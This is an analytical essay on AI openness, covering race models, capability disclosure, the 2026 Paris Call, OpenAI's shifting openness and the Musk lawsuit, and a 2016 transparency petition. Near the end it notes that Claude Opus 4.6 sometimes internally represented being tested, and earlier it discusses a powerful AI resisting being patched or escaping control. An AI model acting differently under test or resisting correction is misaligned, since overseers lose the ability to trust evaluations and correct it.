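A reader who had been puzzled by the 2013 result found this explanation more satisfying than the paper's own. The reader argued that such cliffs mostly don't exist in reality, because nobody can be sure who will win and a company can do well without being first to market. Uncertainty about rivals helps in the 2013 model partly because it blurs the cliff. If there is no cliff, letting teams learn a bit more about each other probably does little harm.

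Another reader doubted that a single final prize was the main problem. This reader thought the worst incentives came from the steady rewards for slightly better AI, as in a game of hundreds of rounds where each round's reward depends on investment in capability. This is a fair objection to both the post and the 2013 paper. Knowing a rival's position might matter much less in such a game.

### When the better team can lose

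Emery-Xu and colleagues turned the objection about certainty into a more general model. Two states compete for a powerful technology, with the same trade-off between safety and performance and the same three states of knowledge, but the state with the higher score wins only with some probability:

chance that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (score₁ − score₂)))

The number m measures how "decisive" the race is. At m = 0, luck alone determines the winner. A lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time at m = 6 and about 99% of the time at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 model.

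They found that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States may learn that they are far apart, in which case they compete less and take more care, or that they are close, in which case both cut corners to get ahead. In a highly decisive race, the harm from close contests outweighs the benefit, so disclosure raises the risk, while in a less decisive race it lowers it. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the effect of disclosure reverses at m = 6.

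The reason is that when m falls, two states that know they are level soon gain little advantage from cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because a weak one can never be sure that it has no chance of winning. As in the 2013 paper, states that know nothing about any capability, including their own, are at least as safe as those that know only their own.

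It is hard to say whether m = 6 describes an unusual race. At that value, a state with a small lead has a 65% chance of winning, which sounds fairly uncertain, but a state that took no precautions would win more than 99% of the time against an equally capable and fully careful rival. The 2013 result may therefore still hold in races where luck plays some part.

In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading AI labs regularly published results on their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety. They thought the 2013 model failed to predict this. This is weak evidence against the model, since it predicts some safety work whenever one team is ahead. The three researchers were more cautious about their own model, and advised readers not to rely too much on any single model.

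Emery, Park and Trager explained in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier draft of the paper, that the answer for AI may depend on where progress comes from. If researchers can reach very advanced AI by running known methods on more computing power, a lead in resources is likely to be decisive, and hiding teams' progress would be safer. If nobody knows which algorithms will work, the race is less decisive and disclosure is more likely to help.

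The new model also relaxes the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. The draft compares this to cutting carbon emissions. Governments that watch only the front-runner could therefore miss part of the danger, though the model doesn't show how large that part is.

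### What governments gain and risk by showing their progress

A government that shows a rival its progress may correct a harmful overestimate of how far it has got. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Einstein, who had urged the United States to work on an atomic bomb, later said he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A government with a large lead might also persuade others that it isn't worth trying to catch up. But showing its progress could instead reveal that the rival is nearly level, or prove that a technology is possible and so attract more competitors.

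Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these possibilities with four cases from the Cold War. In one, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American intelligence could not check this and believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

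The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 was public proof of its progress that nobody could doubt. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but he now made it a priority, and the United States launched its first satellite about four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a case in which rivals learned that they were close and sped up.

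South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and built its first bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. Most countries without nuclear weapons, by contrast, can see how far behind they are and have accepted inspections and civilian technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

These cases fit the model well, but they illustrate it more than they test it, because there is only one case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge. In the missile case, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its boasts. This seems doubtful after Sputnik. It seems more plausible that learning the Soviet Union had only four missiles would have calmed the Americans.

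### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Governments could also strike a bargain like the nuclear treaty's, in which they share more than information about who is ahead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models such a deal for AI. Two states decide in each period whether to do research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. At some unknown point, one more discovery produces "transformative AI", which brings lasting benefit to the state that gets there first and lasting harm to the other.

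Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without having to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

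Money would not work as well as shared technology. If the leader paid the laggard all at once, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. If the leader paid in instalments, it would pull further ahead until the laggard was no longer a threat, and then have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

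The size of the gap matters here too, but differently than in the 2013 model. When the rewards of everyday AI progress are low, the laggard gives up once it is far enough behind. When the rewards are higher, a deal may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and at three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. If the rewards are higher still, the states race whatever the size of the gap.

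In Stafford and Trager's main model, each state can see what the other is doing, but they found that deals can still work when monitoring is imperfect. A laggard could hide a small amount of research, but large-scale cheating would probably require hiring and purchases that others would notice.

A reader might be wary of taking the nuclear comparison too far. The main worry, which Stafford and Trager themselves record, is that some critics think help with civilian nuclear power has spread weapons technology.

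The danger could be greater with AI. In the model, all discoveries lie in a single sequence, so each one the leader shares also brings the laggard a step closer to transformative AI. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only 9 have done so, though alliances that promise nuclear protection are part of the reason.

### What the Paris Call asks its signatories to share

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron had organised. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and says the text is still open to endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine states, now including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including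 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

The declaration calls for quick results in "transparency" without defining the word, but its commitments show that it mostly means strategic openness:

- Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and risk assessments.
- Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate".
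- Signatories commit to information sharing and early warning. They see value in timely reports of serious cyber incidents and failures of AI control, whether between companies, between governments, or from one to the other.

The race models bear most directly on the promise to disclose capabilities. That promise does not specify an audience or whether it covers unreleased models. Rivals can already test a released model, so a report on it may tell them little about who is ahead. A report on an unreleased model could tell them much more, and in a close and decisive race that might lead them to take fewer safety precautions.

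The 2013 model and its successor don't capture the value of incident reports, because every team in them knows exactly how much risk it is taking and so has nothing to learn from another's accident. Real developers can learn from each other's accidents, and a warning about a failure of control might help a rival avoid the same failure without revealing much about the sender's progress.

The declaration will probably have little effect on the race between the leading powers for now. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks enforcement power. Even the companies that did sign promised openness only about what their models can do and what has gone wrong. Independent evaluators might examine a model's internals, but a company could keep every promise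 in the text without knowing how its model produces its outputs.

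## What "open" meant in OpenAI's name, from 2015

OpenAI, which signed the Paris Call, had made a much broader promise of openness when it began. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded it as a non-profit in December 2015. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX, Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Sutskever was a leading machine learning researcher who left Google to direct OpenAI's research.

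In its launch announcement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) promised to "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, to share any patents with the world, and to collaborate freely with other institutions. This was a fairly soft form of technical openness, since researchers who are encouraged to publish can still decide not to. OpenAI did not promise to release trained models or to disclose how capable its systems were.

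They did not promise to understand their systems either. They described deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as designing architectures that can "twist themselves into a wide range of algorithms" depending on the data. A system built that way has very little design legibility.

In the announcement, the founders also wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". A company can distribute AI by publishing its research, or by selling or giving away a finished product while keeping the research secret. In 2015 the founders did not distinguish between these two approaches.

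### Many AIs as a defence

Musk thought distributing AI widely would make it safer. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes his view that "the best defense against the misuse of AI" is to let as many people as possible have AI. He reasoned that if everyone has AI powers, no person or small group can have an "AI superpower".

The journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether their work might also help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and humanity can contain the bad ones, so many AIs would probably stop an occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or bad people got control of it. He also told Levy that anything OpenAI developed "will be available to everyone", a far stronger commitment than the one in the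 announcement.

On this view, OpenAI would make the technology itself available to everybody to create a balance of power. That could work if the AIs in different hands were about equally strong, if defending against an AI attack were not much harder than launching one, and if people could control their AIs. The first well-known reply came within a week and focused on the last condition. Nick Bostrom analysed the argument in 2016.

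### Dr Good and Dr Amoral

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave that reply in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*. He imagined a group in the 1920s who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invented a bomb that anyone could build from Model T parts, but that would destroy half the world if the builder made a mistake. They sent instructions to every household. This prevented a monopoly, but both hemispheres were destroyed within a week.

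Alexander thought Levy was worried about the wrong villain. He argued that if even Dr Evil could control the first superintelligent AI, that would be better than people could reasonably expect. He imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr Amoral wins any fair race by skipping the tests. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr Good, giving that team a head start, which it would lose if Dr Good published everything.

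Suppose Dr Good works out how to build the AI three years before Dr Amoral would, and needs two years for testing. If Dr Good keeps the method secret, the safe AI arrives a year before the dangerous one. If Dr Good publishes it, Dr Amoral can build the dangerous AI at once, two years before the safe one is ready. But if Dr Good's head start is only one year, Dr Amoral finishes first either way, and publishing only makes the dangerous AI arrive sooner. The argument therefore holds only if the careful team's lead is longer than its tests and comes from knowledge that others could copy. In the 2013 race model, a team with a large lead can also be careful, but its lead is fixed, whereas in this example publishing removes it.

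Alexander accepted that openness looks good if AI advances slowly. Many projects would then have systems of similar ability, and people would have time to adjust the systems until they worked well. The main question would be who controlled the systems, and openness was OpenAI's answer to that question.

Alexander instead feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI might be as clever as a cow on 1 January and be building a ring around the sun a month later. The first useful AI would be followed almost immediately by one that nobody controlled, so giving everyone a copy would do little good. His evidence came mostly from evolution, which took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He also thought that once researchers had the basic principles, they might reach human intelligence and then go beyond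 it just by simulating more neurons.

The comparison with evolution is weak evidence about the speed of engineering. The point about neurons has held up better, since companies made much of their later progress by training larger networks. But larger networks were very expensive. OpenAI (2024) recalls that its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power. Someone who downloads the plans for such a system would still need expensive computing power to use them, so Dr Amoral is less of a threat than Alexander supposed, unless Dr Amoral has the resources of a large company.

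The essay's other main premise is that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. The difficulty is what Bostrom calls the control problem, designing AI that does what its designers intend. Alexander pointed out that Google Maps, after years of work by excellent engineers and daily use by tens of millions of people, still occasionally gave directions that led off a cliff. Google could patch it, but a more powerful AI might resist being patched, much as people would resist aliens who came to correct a mistake in human genes. Tests on an AI only as intelligent as a cow would also reveal little about how it would behave once it was smarter than its testers.

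Alexander then asked what danger could be bad enough to justify OpenAI's gamble. He noted that Microsoft had once seemed likely to dominate computing but had not, and that poor people would probably get AI too because copies of software cost almost nothing. If a company grew too powerful, he argued, the government would break it up or regulate it. He thought an AI could defeat the government only if it gained power too suddenly for anyone to react, and in that case OpenAI should not be handing its research to malicious people.

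This is a clever dilemma, but it leaves out a company that becomes powerful slowly with the government's approval, perhaps because the government is a customer. Alexander also says little about a world where AI takes years to improve and remains hard to control, which seems closest to what has happened since. In such a world, publishing gives more people time to find and correct faults, but it also gives careless developers models that nobody can recall. Neither Alexander's argument nor Musk's settles that case. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who petitioned for open-source AI in 2016, also wrote a reply to Alexander.

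### The emails of January 2016

On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email with a link to Alexander's essay. The sender's name is redacted in the published copies, but it was probably Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, Google's AI lab and the rival that worried Musk most. The sender, who had seen Musk and others praise open-source AI in interviews, warned that it was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk, and asked for their counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

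Sutskever replied within the hour and accurately summarised the essay's argument without disputing it. If there is a hard takeoff, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a huge amount of hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

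Sutskever had changed "open" from a claim about what OpenAI discloses to a claim about who benefits from its work. If "open" means that OpenAI shares its science, outsiders can check whether it is open by looking for papers and code. If it means that everyone benefits, OpenAI could be open while publishing nothing, as long as it gave people cheap medicine or a free chatbot. This second meaning is not development openness as this report uses the term, because outsiders need not see any of the work.

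Musk's argument about safety also no longer applied under the new meaning. He wanted many people to have AI so that they could check one another's power. People who only benefit from an AI have no such power, and a company that lets them use its AI over the internet can end their access. Sutskever's definition might still lead to a fair division of wealth, but it would leave control of the technology with whoever built it.

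Sutskever did want to share everything in the short term and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI quoted this email in a 2024 post answering Musk's lawsuit, it ended the quotation in the main text just before those words. The omitted words give a reason for openness unrelated to safety. Good researchers like to publish, and OpenAI was competing for them with Google and Facebook.

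Other emails show that the founders planned exceptions from the start. In June 2015 Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed. In November Altman suggested requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. A few weeks later he told Levy that everything would be available to everyone. In a March 2016 draft answer for the magazine *Wired*, which Musk thought sounded good, Brockman wrote that OpenAI would give away its research for now, might later withhold something dangerous, and would always give away the benefits.

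The founders seem to have been clear about what "open" meant. They agreed fairly early on a two-stage policy, but the name and the launch interviews led the public to expect something simpler.

### Publishing less

OpenAI soon made the policy more explicit. On an early mission page, it promised not to "keep information private for private benefit", but expected to create formal processes for withholding technology over safety concerns. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected to put more emphasis on sharing research on safety, policy and standards.

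The charter also contains an unusual promise that OpenAI would stop competing with another careful project with good values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In the 2013 race model, a team that learns it is slightly behind is tempted to drop its precautions and overtake. OpenAI promised to stop competing instead, but it could keep that promise only if it knew how close the rival was to building AGI. That would require strategic openness from the rival, which the charter could not guarantee.

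OpenAI first withheld a major model on safety grounds in February 2019. The model was GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but kept back the training data, the training code and the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It released a larger version in May, another in August and the full model in November.

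Many machine learning researchers were unimpressed. Critics complained that outsiders could not check OpenAI's results, and that its warnings attracted more publicity than the danger justified. They also doubted that secrecy would achieve much, because a competent group could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had published. Two researchers from Brown University released their own version that August. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it could not know about every threat. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

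*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) calls the concern about GPT-2's weights "misplaced" but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing increasingly capable systems so that society can adapt to each. Altman is probably right that the weights were not very dangerous. It is harder to tell whether the staged release did any good, but holding back the original for the last few months probably made little difference, since the copy from Brown caused no obvious harm.

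OpenAI restricted access to GPT-2 because it was worried about misuse by someone like Dr Evil, whom Levy had asked about. In 2015 Musk had called wide access the best defence against that kind of misuse. Nobody thought that GPT-2 would escape human control, which was the fear in Alexander's essay.

Releasing GPT-2's weights also helped interpretability researchers, a benefit that hardly came up in the argument over whether to release them. These researchers needed a real language model small enough to analyze in detail, and they studied the smallest GPT-2 for years.

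OpenAI later changed its legal documents as well. Its original certificate of incorporation committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", according to a court filing (OpenAI, 2025). In April 2020 OpenAI amended this to "seek to distribute" the technology, the same substitution Sutskever had made in an email four years earlier.

### The argument in court

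Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. The following year, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and accepted a billion dollars from Microsoft. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024. He withdrew that suit in June and filed another in federal court in August. The second suit grew to 26 claims, many of which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed.

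In its public reply to the first suit, OpenAI argued that Musk had understood that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and cited his "Yup". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Musk maintained he had given his money on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a non-profit. In the 2025 filing, OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had attached conditions to the donations, and that the aims in a charity's founding documents apply to every gift and give no single donor special rights. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear but let Musk's claim go to trial.

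The trial began in Oakland in late April. On 30 April OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt confronted Musk with the "Yup" email, according to The Verge's *An "ongoing conversation" around open source*. Savitt also asked whether Musk had made the advanced versions of xAI's model, Grok, open source. "No, but it will," Musk said. In closing arguments, another of OpenAI's lawyers asked why someone who believed AGI had to come from an open-source non-profit would launch xAI as a for-profit company.

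That is an effective attack on Musk's sincerity, but it has little bearing on what OpenAI had promised. Musk's "Yup" is better evidence, because it makes it hard to believe that he expected OpenAI to publish everything forever. But both Sutskever's email and the early mission page tied secrecy to safety, so they don't show that OpenAI was free to keep its work secret for commercial reasons.

OpenAI's explanation at the trial doesn't settle this. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the certificate changed in 2022, and that the defence said the reason was to avoid speeding up competitors. This could be a safety reason, since a developer with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. But any company would want the same thing, whether or not it cared about safety.

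Musk testified that he gave OpenAI $38 million because of its non-profit, open-source mission, but Brockman testified that he had never heard Musk attach a condition to any contribution. According to KTVU, Brockman also answered "No" when asked whether OpenAI had open-sourced any of its technology during Musk's time there. That answer is hard to accept, because OpenAI released Gym, a free toolkit for training and comparing AI agents, in 2016. Brockman may have been thinking only of OpenAI's most advanced models.

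On 18 May the jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, but DW reports that the judge suggested this might be difficult because whether he had met the deadline was a question of fact. The court never decided whether OpenAI had promised to be open source or had broken such a promise.

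The lawyers also didn't get to argue in court about whether openness makes AI safer. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers told them this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" and instructed them not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. Safety came up mainly in relation to Musk's and Altman's characters. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes the central fight as being over whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control.

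### Open weights again

In August 2025, while the lawsuit was under way, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It did not publish their training data, and it does not release the weights of its leading models.

Altman still makes much the same argument for distribution as in 2015. In *Our principles*, he warns that a handful of companies could end up controlling superintelligence, and wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". But he now expects to do this mostly through cheap, easy-to-use products. These give people more than the "fruits" in Sutskever's email, since people can use the AI for their own purposes. But OpenAI still decides what the AI will do for them and can withdraw it.

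OpenAI has meanwhile become more interested in strategic openness, which was missing from its launch announcement. Its *Public policy agenda*, published in June 2026, supports state laws in California, New York and Illinois that emphasise public reporting on safety incidents and evaluations of catastrophic risk.

None of these disputes was about whether anyone understood the models. Sutskever and Musk discussed who should receive the science, the critics of GPT-2 wanted the weights to check its performance, and the lawyers argued about the terms of a gift. Alexander came closest, because he wanted Dr Good to have time to test an AI before running it at full strength. He wanted confidence in how it would behave, but did not discuss whether researchers could get that by looking inside it.

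## A 2016 petition that asked for transparency and open source together

Three months after OpenAI's launch, a much smaller group began a campaign for open AI. Unlike OpenAI's founders, it promised that people would learn how AI works. Bill Hibbard, Nick Baladis and Ben Goertzel conceived an online petition and published it on 11 March 2016 with an article in the magazine *Humanity+*. According to the alumni magazine *On Wisconsin*, Hibbard had spent 26 years at a University of Wisconsin–Madison centre known for weather satellites and visualisation software, then retired to write about AI. Goertzel had co-founded OpenCog, a project to build AGI as open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. Baladis was a student at MIT. Their co-authors were David Hanson, who ran the robot maker Hanson Robotics, and Hruy Tsegaye of iCog Labs, the Ethiopian company that hosted the petition.

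Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, in *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, called for transparency about "what AI is used for and how it works". "What AI is used for" is transparency of use, while "how it works" could mean internal transparency, design legibility or just published code. But the text people signed, *Transparent AI* by Hibbard, Baladis and colleagues, asked them to agree that "transparent, open development of advanced AI technology" was the best option for humanity, which sounds mostly like technical openness.

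### Earlier arguments for open-source AI

Hibbard had already linked transparency and open source in *Open Source AI*, a 2008 workshop paper. Hibbard argued that the people who build superhuman AI will make decisions on everyone's behalf, much as elected officials do. People who act for others may be tempted to serve themselves, and the usual remedy is to let those they represent see their decisions and circumstances. Hibbard concluded that AI needs the same transparency, "which includes an open source design".

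That last step does not follow from the comparison. Voters who want to catch a corrupt minister look at contracts and bank accounts, and the equivalent for an AI company would be its goals, its funding and what it uses its systems for. Hibbard also made the case without that step. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he repeated the passage almost word for word but ended by asking that the public have access to AI's "design and management". In *AI Development Should Be More Transparent* (2015), he did not ask for open source, but accepted that companies have valid reasons for secrecy and wanted to balance them against the public's interest.

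The 2008 paper has a second argument, which does require published designs. Yudkowsky hoped to design an AI that would provably stay friendly to humans. Hibbard doubted this was possible, because such a proof would also have to show what the AI could achieve in the physical world. He thought the next best safeguard was to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws in the design.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, made a similar case. They cited a saying among open-source programmers, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and distrusted any elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone. But they also worried that terrorists might copy an open project and turn it into something destructive. They noted that terrorists had so far made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks and online, but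 admitted that nobody could say how far this would continue to protect people. They intuitively preferred openness, though they thought neither approach was a panacea.

### What each benefit requires

Goertzel and colleagues began with technical faults. Experimental AI systems had reached their goals in ways that broke their designers' unstated assumptions, and hackers might damage other systems. If everyone could see how AI works, computer scientists around the world could find such faults and propose repairs, as they do for the Linux operating system. Such repair requires technical openness, which exposes the system to hackers as well as to people who want to fix it. It also requires skilled readers to be able to recognise faults in what the developer publishes.

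Their argument about persuasion is different. They feared that AI able to talk as well as a person would slip advertising or political messages into conversations, or use peer pressure to change people's views, but they thought people could resist this if they knew it was happening. They also hoped that knowledge of military uses would create pressure for treaties like those against biological and chemical weapons. Both arguments depend on transparency of use, which is separate from open source. A company could admit that its chatbot recommends certain brands for money and keep the code secret, or publish the code without naming the brands that pay.

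They also thought an informed public could keep groups that fall behind in a race to develop AI from taking risks with the public's safety. This would require strategic openness about each group's progress and precautions. But rivals could read the same disclosures, and in a close race like those in the 2013 model, this could lead them to take the risks that the disclosures were supposed to reveal. The article doesn't discuss this possibility.

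Their case for diversity depends mostly on technical openness. They argued that no company or government laboratory can match the range of cultures, professions and values in a large open-source project, and that this variety tends to make a product more robust. They also expected researchers who correct each other's code to become less hostile. Contributors would need to understand the parts they worked on, so a design that was easy to follow would help, but they would not need to know who used the finished system.

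Poorer countries would benefit mainly from permission to copy and adapt AI. Goertzel and colleagues observed that people there often get new technology by pirating software, imitating expensive devices or illegally crossing genetically modified crops with local ones. Open-source AI would let them adapt the technology legally, without waiting for a foreign company to see a profit in it. This is a good argument for free licences, though mainly on grounds of fairness rather than safety. It has little to do with transparency about how AI works, because a clinic can benefit from a free diagnostic program that nobody understands.

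Their most speculative hope was that transparency would reduce fear of AI by making it less unknown. Most of the public cannot read code, so publishing it would reassure them only if experts could explain it. If the experts said they could not explain the system either, people might reasonably become more afraid.

### From published code to "how it works"

Several of these benefits assume that someone who has an AI system's code can find out how the system works. That is often true of programs people write by hand. Imagine a shopping assistant that ranks products with the formula

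score = match with the customer's request + 2 × payment from the seller

Anyone who reads this can see that sellers are paying for a higher ranking and can work out how much each payment is worth.

If the company trained a neural network to talk to customers and rewarded it whenever they bought something, the published code would show the size of the network, the training method and the reward for sales. That would help outsiders see what the company was trying to achieve. But it would not show whether the network had learned to flatter customers, exaggerate or put pressure on lonely people. That behavior would be encoded in the weights, which outsiders would still have to decipher even if the company released them.

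In *Transparent AGI* (2016), a blog post defending the petition, Goertzel wrote that an AGI should learn to respond to the peculiarities of human nature, because programmers would not want to code them in one at a time. Readers of the code would therefore be least likely to find the behaviour that mattered most to the petition's argument about persuasion.

Developers with all of their own code were in the same position. When OSTP, the White House science office, asked for public comments on AI that summer, DeepMind replied that it was still working on tools to "interrogate and explain" the models it built. The chip maker NVIDIA wrote that people often developed deep neural networks by trial and error, and that the field needed to better understand how a network's layers and connections affect its performance.

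The comparison with Linux is weaker for the same reason. A programmer who finds a bug in an operating system can usually trace it to the faulty lines and rewrite them. A fault that a network has learned isn't in lines of code, so people mostly find it by testing and often try to fix it with more training.

Goertzel and colleagues welcomed the open-source AI software of Google and Facebook, some of which revealed even less. Google's best-known release was TensorFlow, a toolkit for building neural networks. Reading its code could teach someone how to train a network, but would reveal nothing about the networks Google had already trained or what it used them for.

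Publication can still help people understand trained systems, as later interpretability research on released weights showed. The petitioners were right that many outsiders could contribute, but they underestimated how much of that contribution would have to be new research.

### Krakovna asks for one without the other

On 15 March Hibbard (2016), in *Getting the word out about the petition*, asked the campaign's new mailing list to publicise the petition. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, replied that evening. She considered transparency about AI's uses and workings "very important", but thought it "suboptimal" to combine this with openness of advanced AI. She wrote that open-sourcing such systems would be dangerous because laypeople might do harm with buggy code and bad actors might use code that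 had no safeguards against them.

She added that OpenAI took a similar view. She quoted an interview in which one of its researchers said the company did not have to share everything and that its name was in that sense "a misnomer". The founders' emails were still private, but readers of the interview could learn that OpenAI's openness had limits.

Krakovna separated the demand for transparency from the demand for open source, but she didn't explain in her short message how the public would learn how an AI works without its code. A developer could publish explanations or give the code to inspectors. The public would then have to trust the developer or the inspectors, which Hibbard wanted to avoid. Krakovna worked out a more detailed position in an article that August.

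### Hibbard's defence

Hibbard (2016) replied the next day in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* and confirmed that the demand for transparency "includes a call for open source AI". Most of his reply is about Scott Alexander's essay against open AI, which raised the same worry about dangerous people.

He argued that secret projects would be hard to hide. The first human-level AI would need computing power that only a few institutions had, and it would have to interact with the world to learn. Governments could look for both signs, with AI's help, and stop the projects they found. For this to work, AI must not improve so fast that the authorities have no time to act. Hibbard thought a sudden leap was unlikely, partly because of how brains grow. Mammal brains differ in volume by a factor of about 10,000, yet the number of steps needed to cross the network of neurons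 stays at about 2.6. If each neuron connects to k others, a signal can reach roughly k^2.6 neurons in that many steps, so a brain with N neurons needs about

k = N^(1/2.6)

connections per neuron. By this rough estimate, 100 times as many neurons would need about six times as many connections each, or nearly 600 times as many in total. Artificial networks need not be wired like brains, but Hibbard was right that larger ones would be expensive, as OpenAI's leaders realised a year later.

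Goertzel had been much less hopeful about detection in 2012, when he and Pitt wrote that if one nation ignored a ban on AGI, others would find this much harder to discover than a nuclear test, and that monitoring AGI development would be "next to impossible". The actual difficulty probably lies between these two views. A very large data centre is hard to conceal, but an outside observer cannot easily tell whether it is training a dangerous AI or serving videos.

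The bigger weakness is that running a finished AI usually takes far less computing power than creating it. Detection might catch someone who tries to build a powerful system from published methods, but it would be much less effective against Krakovna's layperson, who downloads a system that someone else built.

Hibbard used the Volkswagen scandal to show why the public needs code. Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software cut emissions during official tests and allowed far more on the road. Hibbard wrote that trade secrecy had let the company say its software did one thing when it did another. This is a strong reason not to accept a company's own account of its product. The example also suits his case unusually well, because engineers had written the deception into an ordinary program, where a reader could have found it. However, the researchers who first exposed the difference in emissions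 found it by measuring exhaust on the road, without seeing the code.

A trained model might behave differently in tests even if its code contains no instruction to do so. Anthropic's auditors could not have learned from the training code that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented internally that it was being tested.

In his last argument, Hibbard asked how anyone would know that Alexander's Dr Good really was good. He expected a few large AIs to dominate, because intelligence brings money and money buys more intelligence. He also expected companies to capture any regulator, because AI is so complicated. He therefore wanted "overwhelming public opinion" against large secret projects, strong enough that the best developers would refuse to work on them. Musk hoped that many AIs would keep one another in check, whereas Hibbard wanted the public to watch a few powerful developers, which might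 be possible without giving everyone a copy of their systems.

He had suggested something like that himself. Replying as Bill (2016) to a message of 11 March, he explained that the campaign only wanted to build support for transparency, and that its authors knew achieving it raised complex questions. Speaking for himself, he speculated that there could be "monitoring or inspection depending on scale of computing power", much as governments treat weapons and banks according to their size. Inspectors could examine the largest systems without publishing them. Such inspection would have met much of Krakovna's objection, but he did not mention it in his formal reply five days later.

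### A deliberate package with a missing step

Hibbard and Goertzel clearly meant to ask for both transparency and open source. Hibbard had treated open source as part of transparency in 2008, and he continued to do so after Krakovna had shown him how to separate them. Goertzel described "free/open/transparent AI" as a single cause on his website, and linked the petition to both men's earlier papers.

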